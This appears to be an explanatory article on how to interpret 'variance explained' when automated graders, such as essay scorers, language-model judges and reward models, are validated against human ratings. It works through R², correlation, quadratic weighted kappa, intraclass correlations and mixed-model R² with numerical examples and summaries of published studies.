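# Interpreting explained variance when automated graders reproduce human ratings

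## Ratings, graders and what it means to explain variance

An automated grader is a program that scores things in place of a person. Schools and testing companies use such programs on essays, and AI developers use them on the answers that language models produce. Before relying on one, researchers usually run it on items that people have already rated and report how closely the two sets of scores match. They often report the match as the percentage of variance in the human ratings that the grader's scores "explain", such as 60%. This percentage is a ratio, not a mark out of a hundred for the grader. It depends on which formula the researchers used, whether they predicted one person's ratings or an average over several people, how much the raters disagreed, and which items they rated.

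### The table behind a validation study

Nearly every study of this kind fits into one table. Each row is an item, meaning the thing people rate, such as an essay, a model's answer or an argument. Each column is a rater, meaning a person who scores items. A much-used small example comes from Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, a guide to measuring how far raters agree. The textbook chapter *Intraclass Correlation* reprints it with the averages added:

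| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
| Average | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

The last column shows the consensus rating, which is the average of several raters' scores for one item. The bottom row shows that rater 2 is far harsher than rater 1 on the same six items. All four raters still gave item 5 their highest score, though rater 3 gave item 3 the same score.

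A validation study adds an automated grader's scores to a table of human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) built a table with 300 rows, each an answer that a small language model had written to one of 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100 without seeing any machine scores. Two language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same answers using a written rubric. Tiwari averaged the nine human scores for each answer into a consensus rating and compared each model's scores with it.

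### Kinds of automated grader

Automated essay scorers have the longest history of public testing. Around 2012, the Hewlett Foundation sponsored an open competition to test whether algorithms could predict the scores that human raters give to essays and short answers. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2024) reports that studies at the time concluded that machine scoring was suitable for low-stakes tests. They also concluded that it could serve as a second reader in high-stakes tests, pending more work on fairness and validity.

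A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an item, usually against criteria given in the prompt. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes scoring text that another model wrote from labelling text from other sources. The statistics are the same for both uses. Such judges have spread well beyond computer science. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies in medicine and found moderate to strong alignment with experts in many settings, with large differences between tasks, rubrics and models.

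A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to score answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better by a person or by another program. The reward model gives every answer a single number $r$, and training adjusts these numbers so that the formula

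$$P(\text{answer 1 beats answer 2})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

fits the recorded choices. A lead of one point, for instance, corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Developers then use the scores to train another model, to pick the best of several answers or to filter data. Because the training data are choices, researchers often test reward models by accuracy. In *DualEval* (2026), one reward model picked the answer that people preferred in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs, and another in 70.8%. Explained variance becomes available when people have given numerical ratings.

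People use these programs mainly because they are cheaper and faster than human raters. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary researcher who grades 100 model answers on a ten-point rubric, finds the work too slow and hands it to an automated grader. To check whether she can trust the grader, she runs it on the same 100 answers and compares its scores with her own.

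She could not settle the matter by checking the grader against itself. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of Tiwari's answers, yet its scores matched the human ones poorly. Agreement among several machine judges is not enough either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, found that three language-model judges agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, but did not track the human consensus. Comparison with people also has limits. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, point out that researchers typically validate a judge by correlating its scores with some reference, which covers only one aspect of the scores' validity.

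### Variance, correlation and R²

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. Write $H_i$ for the human rating of item $i$, $\bar H$ for the average human rating and $n$ for the number of items. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i-\bar H)^2 .$$

Suppose four items have human ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and an automated grader gives them 3, 4, 6 and 7.

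| Item | Human | Grader | Human minus average (5) | Squared | Human minus grader | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −3 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | | | 20 | | 2 |

The total squared deviation is 20, so the variance is 20/4 = 5. Someone who knew nothing about the items except their average could do no better than guess 5 every time, and the squared errors would add up to 20. Using the grader's scores $G_i$ as guesses brings that sum down to 2. R² is the proportional reduction:

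$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum (H_i-G_i)^2}{\sum (H_i-\bar H)^2}=1-\frac{2}{20}=0.90 .$$

The grader explains 90% of the variance in these ratings. A grader that gave every item a 5 would get an R² of 0, and one with a larger total squared error would get a negative R².

Because variance is in squared units, the percentage of variance explained is larger than the percentage reduction in typical error. The typical human rating lies about 2.24 points from the average (the square root of 5), and the grader's typical error is about 0.71 points (the square root of 2/4). Explaining 90% of the variance therefore cuts the typical error by 68%. At an R² of 0.50, the cut would be only 29%.

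The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely two columns follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height:

$$r=\frac{\sum (H_i-\bar H)(G_i-\bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum (H_i-\bar H)^2\;\sum (G_i-\bar G)^2}} .$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. In the example, the numerator is 14 and the denominator is $\sqrt{20\times 10}$, so the correlation is 0.99. The regression line is the straight line that predicts the human ratings from the grader's scores with the smallest total squared error. Here it is $-2+1.4\,G$, so a grader score of 3 becomes a prediction of 2.2, and a score of 7 becomes 7.8. The squared correlation, 0.98, is the R² of these adjusted predictions, not of the grader's original scores.

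Correlations also look weaker when squared than their verbal labels suggest. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of language-model judges, calls correlations from 0.60 to 0.79 "strong", but a correlation of 0.60 leaves 64% of the variance unexplained even after the best straight-line adjustment. Tiwari's two judges had correlations of 0.275 and 0.340 with the consensus rating, so they explained only about 8% and 12% of its variance, even with the same adjustment.

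### The law of total variance

A theorem called the law of total variance gives the phrase "share of variance explained" an exact meaning. Sort the items into groups, so that all items with the same grader score sit together. The variance of the human ratings then equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance inside the groups:

$$\mathrm{Var}(H)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[H\mid G]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(H\mid G)\big].$$

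Here $E[H\mid G]$ is the average human rating among items with grader score $G$. The first term on the right is the explained variance, and the second is the variance that remains once the grader score is known.

A cruder grader scores the same four items, marking A and B "fail" and C and D "pass". The failing items have ratings of 2 and 4, which average 3, and the passing items have ratings of 6 and 8, which average 7. The variance of the group averages is 4 and the variance within each group is 1, which add up to the total variance of 5. The cruder grader therefore explains 4/5, or 80%, of the variance in the ratings.

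The law gives misleading results when groups are tiny. The original grader gave four different scores to four items, so each group contains one item and has no variation within it. The explained share is therefore 100%, even though the grader missed two ratings by a full point. With many items per score, the problem fades, and the group averages become the best possible predictions from the grader's score alone. Stratton and Thor (2026), in *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects*, use this ideal, the fit of the best predictive model, as their general definition of R². In practice, researchers either score the grader's raw numbers, as in the calculation that gave 0.90, or fit a simple model such as a straight line.

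### What "explained" means

In everyday English, to explain a rating is to say why the rater gave it. We can't learn that from an R² of 0.90. Stratton and Thor show how much prediction and causation can differ, using data from Project STAR, an experiment on school class sizes. Class size predicts 8% of the variation in pupils' reading scores but causally explains only 3%, because small and large classes also differ in other ways that affect reading. Their causal measure equals zero for any variable that has no effect on the outcome. By that standard, an automated grader explains none of the variance in a study like Tiwari's, where the raters never saw its scores. Any match between its scores and their ratings arises because both are based on the same text.

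A grader can predict human ratings well without using the same features of the items as the raters did. Suppose items A to D are essays of 300, 400, 600 and 700 words. A program that counts the words and divides by 100 produces 3, 4, 6 and 7, and its R² is 0.90, the same as that of the grader in the example. The human raters may have judged only the quality of the reasoning. If the better reasoners in this small group also wrote more, the word counter predicts their marks without assessing reasoning at all, and the percentage of variance explained cannot distinguish it from a program that does assess reasoning.

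Even the word "predicted" needs a qualification. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, reserves predictive power for performance on new data and warns that figures computed on the data used to fit a model tend to be too optimistic. The regression line above has this problem because its slope and intercept came from the same four ratings it then predicted. A language-model judge can have the same problem without any regression. Chehbouni and colleagues describe choosing a model and revising its prompt as normal steps before the final scoring. A team that makes those choices using the items it later reports results on has fitted its grader to those items.

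### Three questions about a reported percentage

To interpret the sentence "the grader explains 60% of the variance", a reader needs to know which quantity's variance is meant, how much of that variance could be explained, and which items the figure covers.

The blog post *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me* (2024) gives an example of the first. Suppose people in half the states vote Republican with probability 0.45 and people in the other half with probability 0.55. Knowing a voter's state explains only 1% of the variance in individual votes, because the predictions have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.05 and the votes have one of 0.5. But it explains all the variance in vote share between states. Ratings show a similar pattern. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and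 language-model judges rated samples of model behaviour on traits such as deference and guardedness. For single samples, the correlation between the average human rating and the average judge rating ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models being rated.

How much variance a grader can explain depends on how consistent the raters are. If two people give the same essay different marks, part of the variance is noise that no program can predict from the essay. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) therefore treats each mark as a true score plus random error, where the true score is the average an item would get from infinitely many comparable raters. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) likewise measures its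 graders by the share of true-score variance they predict. A fixed threshold doesn't account for rater consistency. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) describes a framework for high-stakes tests that requires human–machine agreement of at least 0.70, the level at which the program explains about half the variance in human scores. That may be nearly all the predictable variance if raters are erratic, but it is a poor result if they hardly differ, so the framework also compares the program's agreement with that between two humans.

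R² also depends on which items the researchers chose, because its denominator is the spread of those items' human ratings. Suppose the human ratings in the worked example were 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 instead, and the grader made the same errors as before, one point on the first item and one on the last. The squared error would still be 2, but the total squared deviation would shrink from 20 to 5, and R² would fall from 0.90 to 0.60. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *x explains z of the variance in y* gives the example of vitamin C, which may predict health less well than it once did because most people now get enough of it, although its effect on the body has not changed. In the study of 25 models, the researchers picked the 300 samples for human rating to cover low, middle and high judge scores. They cautioned that this deliberately wide range inflates the agreement figures, which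 hold only for that subset.

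## R-squared, squared correlation and calibration

In the four-item example, the same grader had an R² of 0.90 and a squared correlation of 0.98, and a researcher could report either figure as the variance it explains. Some researchers report a third figure, which is one minus the ratio of the error variance to the variance of the human ratings. The three figures can differ widely, and one can be negative while another is fairly high. The differences depend on how far the grader's average is from the human average and how widely the grader's scores spread.

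### Three formulas for explained variance

Write $b=\bar G-\bar H$ for the offset, which is the grader's average score minus the average human rating. Write $s_G$ and $s_H$ for the two standard deviations. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between a grader's score and the human rating. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Applying that to the differences gives

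$$\mathrm{MSE}=b^2+s_G^2+s_H^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,H),$$

where the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(G,H)$, equals $r\,s_G\,s_H$.

Raw R² is calculated from the grader's scores as given and equals $1-\mathrm{MSE}/s_H^2$. Using the variance of the errors instead of the MSE removes the squared offset, $b^2$, and gives $1-(\mathrm{MSE}-b^2)/s_H^2$. This version has no settled name, but "offset-free R²" describes it well enough. The squared correlation, r², is the R² after the best straight line has corrected both the offset and the spread of the scores.

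To compare the three, express the offset and the grader's spread in units of the human standard deviation, as $d=b/s_H$ and $k=s_G/s_H$. Some rearranging then gives

$$\text{offset-free }R^2=r^2-(k-r)^2,\qquad \text{raw }R^2=r^2-(k-r)^2-d^2.$$

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) give the same breakdown for a grader's prediction of true scores in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a report from the testing organisation ETS. Both subtracted terms are squares, so r² is never the smallest of the three figures and is usually the largest.

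Suppose the grader's scores and the human ratings both have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8 and the grader's average is half a point too high. The three formulas give:

| Figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r² | 0.8² | 0.64 |
| Offset-free R² | 1 − (1 + 1 − 1.6) | 0.60 |
| Raw R² | 1 − (0.25 + 1 + 1 − 1.6) | 0.35 |

The four-item grader had no offset, so the entire drop from a squared correlation of 0.98 to an R-squared of 0.90 came from its narrow spread. Its scores ran from 3 to 7, while the human ratings ran from 2 to 8.

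Squaring a correlation also removes its sign. A grader with a correlation of −0.8 tends to give the worst items the highest scores, but it has the same r² of 0.64 as the grader in the table. Its raw R² would be −2.85.

### Negative R² and shrinkage

Raw R² is negative whenever a grader's squared error is larger than that of a constant guess of the human average. In the worked case, an offset of 0.8 instead of 0.5 would make it negative. Raw R² can also be negative without an offset. If the grader's scores then spread as widely as the human ratings, raw R² equals $2r-1$, which is negative for any correlation below 0.5. Some language models rank philosophical arguments well but still have a larger squared error than a constant guess.

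If a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings and the same mean and spread, raw R² is −0.20. When this grader scores an item two standard deviations above the mean, the human rating is on average only 0.8 standard deviations above it, so the grader's extreme scores tend to be too extreme. Multiplying every score's distance from the mean by 0.4 raises raw R² to 0.16, which is the squared correlation and the highest value any straight-line adjustment can achieve. This changes neither the order of the items nor the correlation, so the grader is no better at telling good items from bad ones.

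Shrinking the scores can distort the pass rate if someone applies a pass mark. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and the pass mark is one standard deviation above average. About 16% of items pass on the human ratings, but only about 0.6% pass on the shrunken scores. Under these assumptions, the shrunken scores still lead to the fewest wrong decisions, because an item passes only when it is more likely than not to deserve it.

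### Which figure suits which use

The squared correlation is the right choice if someone will rescale the scores before using them, or will only compare items that the same grader scored. In testing, according to Casabianca and colleagues, the scale of the automated scores does not matter if they feed into a statistical model that produces the final result, or if the testing company converts them to a common scale afterwards. The scale can matter when a test adds scores together, because a higher average makes a question look easier and a wider spread gives that question more weight in the total.

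Raw R² is the better choice when decisions depend on the score itself, as when a school fails every essay below 60 or a developer discards every model answer below 6. It still averages over the whole scale, so anyone using a particular threshold should also count the errors at that threshold.

Offset-free R² is suitable when scores are used to measure differences in points, such as how much a student's second draft improved on the first, because a constant offset cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. An error in the spread does not cancel. The Python library scikit-learn has separate functions for raw R² (`r2_score`) and offset-free R² (`explained_variance_score`), so "explained variance" in a paper that gives no formula could refer to either.

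### Fitted and held-out R²

When researchers fit a straight line and measure its errors on the same items, R² equals r² and cannot be negative. The optimism Shmueli warns about is greatest with few items. If the scores had nothing to do with the ratings, the fitted R² would still average $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ items, which is about 4% with 25 items and 33% with four.

Held-out R² is calculated on items that were not used to fit the line. Because the example has only four items, we can leave out one at a time, fit the line to the other three and predict the one left out. The squared errors total 1.41, compared with 0.40 when the line is fitted to all four. Against the total squared deviation of 20, R² falls from 0.98 to 0.93. The raw R² is 0.90, so rescaling still helps here, but the gain is about 0.03 instead of 0.08.

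An r² computed on new items differs from a held-out R² because computing the correlation in effect fits a new slope and intercept to those items. A held-out R² is calculated from the errors that the original slope and intercept produce on them.

### Quadratic weighted kappa and absolute agreement

Essay-scoring studies usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which researchers first developed to measure agreement between two raters. The standard calculation starts with a table of how often each pair of scores occurs, such as a 3 from one rater and a 5 from the other. It weights each pair by the squared gap between the scores, then compares the total with the total expected if the two raters' scores were unrelated. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the table is unnecessary. In the notation above,

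$$\mathrm{QWK}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{s_G^2+s_H^2+b^2}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,H)}{s_G^2+s_H^2+b^2}.$$

RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a program that evaluates scoring engines, uses the same formula for scores that are not whole numbers. It cites Haberman's *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy* (2019) for the derivation. That report stresses how differently the two kinds of measure should be used.

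R² and QWK have different denominators because R² compares the grader with a constant guess, while QWK compares it with a random pairing of the same two sets of scores. A random pairing is much easier to beat, so QWK is positive whenever the correlation is. The grader with a correlation of 0.4 and a matching spread has a QWK of 0.40 and a raw R² of −0.20. A QWK of 0.40 counts as "moderate" agreement under the convention that *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adopts for essay scoring.

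Raw R² and QWK also respond differently to shrinkage. Vaughn and Justice proved that the linear predictions with the highest QWK are the least-squares predictions rescaled to have the same variance as the human ratings. Shrinking the scores of the 0.4 grader raises its raw R² from −0.20 to 0.16 but lowers its QWK from 0.40 to 0.28. Tuning a grader for one measure will therefore make it worse on the other.

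In the case with a correlation of 0.8 and an offset of 0.5, QWK is 0.71, just above the customary minimum of 0.70, even though the grader is half a standard deviation too lenient. Casabianca and colleagues list a separate rule of thumb that the offset should be less than 0.15 standard deviations, and this grader's offset is more than three times that. *Beyond Holistic Scores* notes that QWK also depends on the distribution of scores and the definition of the scale, and that its squared penalty may not match what the rubric treats as a serious error. Errors in the human ratings also limit how high QWK can go, and *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* derives that limit.

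The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a family of measures that divide the variance in ratings among its sources. Its absolute-agreement versions behave much like QWK. For two columns of scores and many items, the single-rating version is almost identical to QWK, so it also falls when one column is higher or more spread out than the other.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this measure to test whether the choice of grading scale affects how well language models agree with people. They drew 25 items from each of six benchmarks, on tasks such as rating sentence similarity, toxicity and summary quality. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored all 150 items three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. The researchers then compared the average human and model scores for each item.

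| Scale | Absolute agreement (ICC) | Average gap, as share of scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

If people and models had simply stretched their scores to fit each scale, the ICC would have been the same in every row. Some of the difference must come from raters using the scales differently, or from noise. Li and colleagues recommend 0–5, but its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013. The best scale also varied between benchmarks, from 0–100 for sentence similarity to 0–10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. With 25 items per benchmark, these rankings are weak evidence for any one scale.

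The type of task made a much larger difference. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity but 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench. For summaries, the correlation was fairly high but the ICC was much lower. Li and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the ICC, since offsets and mismatched spreads do not lower a correlation. However, a low ICC does not necessarily mean large errors. The average gap on MT-Bench was 8.5% of the scale, smaller than the 13.0% for toxicity, even though toxicity had a higher ICC of 0.862.

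### An audit of twelve essay graders

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how large offsets can be in practice. The main test used 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1000. Twelve language models from four providers scored every essay three times against the official rubric. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores, but no outside party confirmed the date. The work is a single-author preprint.

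The models' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Their offsets ranged from 30 points too lenient to 189 points too harsh, a spread of 219 points. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays and may not be a sound standard for harshness, but that would not affect the spread between the models. On a second set of English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the harshest model was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

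Sunkavalli reports each model's offset and typical error, and equates 133 points with 0.74 human standard deviations. That puts the standard deviation near 180 points, from which approximate R² values follow for three of the models:

| Model | Offset | Typical error | r² | Offset-free R² | Raw R² | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 165 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 183 | 0.25 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
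| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 243 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.82 | 0.25 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick have the same correlation with the human scores, but one predicts them far worse than a constant guess and the other somewhat better. Nearly all of Sonnet's shortfall comes from its harshness. Llama 3.3 has a small offset, but its scores spread about as widely as the human ones, and with a correlation of 0.50 that leaves it level with a constant guess. It still ties for the highest QWK of all twelve models. (Sunkavalli computed QWK for each of the rubric's five criteria and averaged the results, so that column is not exactly comparable with the others.)

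These offsets would change many pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Amazon Nova Lite's scores. Offsets can also change when a provider updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that switched versions between two years could mistake the change for a sharp decline in its students' writing.

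In an exploratory analysis added after the main study, Sunkavalli tested several corrections, each using up to 100 human-scored essays, and measured the errors on 400 others. Without correction, the models' typical error averaged 191 points. Subtracting each model's offset reduced it to 160 points, and a straight-line correction reduced it to 154. R² rose from about −0.12 to 0.21 with the offset correction and to 0.27 with the straight-line correction. The value of 0.27 is roughly the average r² of the twelve models. Ten scored essays were enough to reduce the error to 167 points.

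A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of a model's scores to the human distribution, did worse, with an error of 178 points. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but the formulas may explain it more simply. Matching the distributions gives the model's scores the same spread as the human ratings, so R² should be about $2r-1$. At the average correlation of 0.515, R² would be 0.03, which corresponds to an error of about 177 points.

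### Does a grader that ranks well need calibration?

A common objection is that none of this matters if the grader is monotone, meaning it always gives a higher score to an item that people rate higher. For instance, a developer who wants the best of ten answers needs only their order, which would stay the same if every score rose by 200 points.

The objection is correct for that use. Sunkavalli's audit also gives it some support in a related case, choosing between graders. When Sunkavalli removed each model's offsets and ranked the models again by QWK, 16 pairs changed places, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. The test could detect only changes of about 0.11 or more in QWK, so smaller effects remain possible.

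The objection fails once someone averages the scores. Suppose a grader's score is the square of the human rating divided by 10, which preserves the order of the answers. One AI system produces two answers that people rate 5 and 5, and another produces answers rated 1 and 8. People rate the first system higher on average, 5 to 4.5. The grader scores the second higher, 3.25 to 2.5, because squaring exaggerates the high rating. Benchmarks routinely compare averages like these, so a grader could rank every answer correctly and still rank the systems in the wrong order.

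Miscalibration also causes problems when scores are compared with a threshold, between graders, or between versions of the same grader. Scores can be calibrated later, but this requires human ratings, and an old calibration may not carry over. In Sunkavalli's audit, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted the models' harshness by between −0.79 and +0.41 human standard deviations. A single offset may not be enough even within one set of essays. On two of the four English sets, the models were relatively harsher on better essays, and on another they were relatively more lenient on them.

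With a correlation of about 0.5, real graders also often order items differently from people, and no rescaling that preserves a grader's order can fix that. After Sunkavalli corrected Nova Lite's offset, 10% of all essays still wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a method that can go further. It converts the probabilities a language model gives to each possible rating into a single underlying score, then uses a small number of human ratings to estimate where people draw the lines between one rating and the next. This simple version keeps the underlying scores in the same order, but it still improved predictions of human ratings on new items. The fuller version also estimates how features such as length or tone push the model's ratings away from human ones, and subtracts their effect. If a model favours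 long answers more than people do, the correction can move a short answer above a long one.

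## Explained variance when several people rate the same items

The calculations so far compared a grader with a single column of human ratings. Many validation studies have several columns because several people rated every item, as nine did in Tiwari's study. Researchers can then estimate how much of the variance comes from differences between items, how much from some raters being harsher than others, and how much from everything else. They can also use the same ratings to calculate several other statistics that people describe as "variance explained", and the values can differ widely.

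### Splitting a rating into parts

The usual model treats the rating that rater $j$ gives item $i$ as a sum of four parts:

$$X_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the item effect $a_i$ is how far the item's true score is above or below it. The rater effect $b_j$ is the rater's leniency or severity, which shifts all of that person's ratings by the same amount. The residual $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. Suppose the overall mean is 5 and an essay's true score is 1.2 points above it. If the rater's severity lowers the rating by 0.4 points and the residual is +0.3, the essay gets 6.1.

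The residual mixes disagreement with chance. A rater who dislikes first-person essays would mark them down every time, while a rater who hesitates between a 6 and a 7 might choose differently tomorrow. If each person rates each item only once, researchers cannot tell the two apart.

When the parts are unrelated to each other, their variances, called variance components, add up to the variance of the ratings. Suppose the item component is 0.60, the rater component is 0.10 and the residual component is 0.30. They add up to 1.00, so each is also a share of the total variance.

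Researchers estimate the components from the averages in the table. In Shrout and Fleiss's example of six items and four raters, the residual variance is 1.02. The item averages have a variance of 2.81, but this includes a quarter of the residual variance, about 0.25, because each average is taken over four ratings. Subtracting it leaves 2.56 for the items. The same kind of correction to the variance of the rater averages gives 5.24 for the raters. Items therefore account for 29% of the variance, raters for 59% and the residual for 12%, although estimates from so few ratings are rough.

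### The most a grader can explain

An automated grader normally gives each item one score, $G_i$, whoever the human rater is. Its error on a single human rating is

$$X_{ij}-G_i=(\mu+a_i-G_i)+b_j+e_{ij}.$$

A perfect grader would give every item its true score and reduce the bracket to zero. The other two terms would remain, and their variances add up to 0.40. R² for single ratings therefore cannot exceed 1 − 0.40 = 0.60.

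That limit applies when researchers pool the ratings of all raters. Within one rater's ratings, severity is constant and adds no variance, so a perfect grader's squared correlation with them would be about 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. The limit is also higher for averages of several ratings. A program that knew who was rating could pass 60% even on single ratings, because it could learn to predict each rater's harshness and particular dislikes as well as the differences between items.

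### Eta squared and its variants

Eta squared (η²) is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If each item is a group of ratings, the example gives

$$\eta^2=\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.10+0.30}=0.60.$$

Partial eta squared leaves the other identified sources out of the denominator. Without rater severity, it is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67.

The partial form depends on which sources of variance a study can separate, so it cannot be compared across designs. Suppose two more teams study items and people that vary as much as those in the first study. The second team gives every item to a different set of raters, so it cannot separate severity from the residual. Its error variance is 0.40 and its partial eta squared is 0.60. The third team has each person rate every item twice, which splits the residual into 0.20 for stable disagreement and 0.10 for chance. If it uses only chance as the error,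 its partial eta squared is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86.

Olejnik and Algina proposed generalized eta squared in 2003 to make such comparisons easier. Its denominator includes variance from natural differences, such as the severity of raters, but excludes variance the researchers created. In the example, generalized eta squared is 0.60. Suppose the researchers then had everyone score the items under both a strict and a lenient rubric, which added 0.25 to the variance. Ordinary eta squared would fall to 0.60/1.25 = 0.48, but generalized eta squared would remain 0.60.

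All these figures assume known variance components. In a real table, eta squared tends to be too high because the group averages contain noise. In Shrout and Fleiss's table it is 0.33, compared with the corrected item share of 0.29. Small groups make this worse, as with the law of total variance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two language models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times and recorded each model's flip rate, which is how often it departed from its most common verdict. Task category had an eta squared of about 0.31 for these flip rates. But there were only 58 flip rates in ten categories, and randomly assigned categories would give an average eta squared of 9/57, or 0.16. The standard correction reduces 0.31 to about 0.18.

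### Forms of the intraclass correlation

Intraclass correlations are ratios of the same components. Absolute-agreement forms count differences in severity as error, while consistency forms ignore them. Either kind can describe a single rating or an average, in which the error components shrink in proportion to the number of raters. For the example with four raters, the main forms are:

| | Single rating | Average of four |
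|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.30) = 0.60 | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.025 + 0.075) = 0.86 |
| Consistency | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67 | 0.60/(0.60 + 0.075) = 0.89 |

Shrout and Fleiss label the absolute-agreement forms ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k), where k is the number of raters, and the consistency forms ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k). They use ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k) for studies in which different people rate each item, so severity cannot be separated from the residual. ICC(3,k) equals Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether the questions on a test give consistent results.

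The same ratings can give very different intraclass correlations (ICCs), depending on which form is used. In Shrout and Fleiss's table, the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.29 for single ratings and 0.62 for averages, while the ICC for consistency is 0.71 for single ratings and 0.91 for averages. A report that gives only "ICC = 0.91" could therefore describe raters whose individual marks differ by several points. This ICC also does not measure an automated grader's performance, since it is calculated only from the human ratings.

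### Marginal and conditional R²

Researchers with several ratings per item often fit a mixed model, which is a regression that includes random effects for items and raters:

$$X_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1G_i+u_i+v_j+e_{ij}.$$

The fixed part, $\beta_0+\beta_1G_i$, is the straight-line prediction from the grader's score. The item intercept $u_i$ is the difference between the item's true score and that prediction, and $v_j$ is the rater's severity. Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2013) popularised two R² values for models like this. Marginal R² is the share of total variance explained by the fixed part alone, while conditional R² also includes the variance explained by the random effects.

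Suppose the grader captures half of the item variance. The fixed part then has a variance of 0.30 and the item intercepts have the other 0.30, so marginal R² is 0.30. Conditional R² is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.70. Compare this grader with a useless one and a perfect one:

| Grader | Fixed part | Item intercepts | Rater severity | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |
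| Captures half | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Perfect | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Conditional R² is the same in every row because the item intercepts account for whatever variation between items the grader's scores don't explain. The model estimates those intercepts from human ratings of the same items, so it can't do this for a new essay that nobody has rated. Marginal R² is therefore the figure that describes the grader, but like r², it ignores errors in the grader's calibration.

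Rights and Sterba (2019) proposed a framework that divides the total variance among its sources and lets researchers state which sources they count as explained. Researchers using it would report that the grader accounts for 0.30 of the total variance, other differences between items for 0.30 and rater severity for 0.10. Readers could then see that the grader captured half of the item variance, which neither 0.30 nor the combined 0.70 shows alone.

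### Generalizability theory and graders as raters

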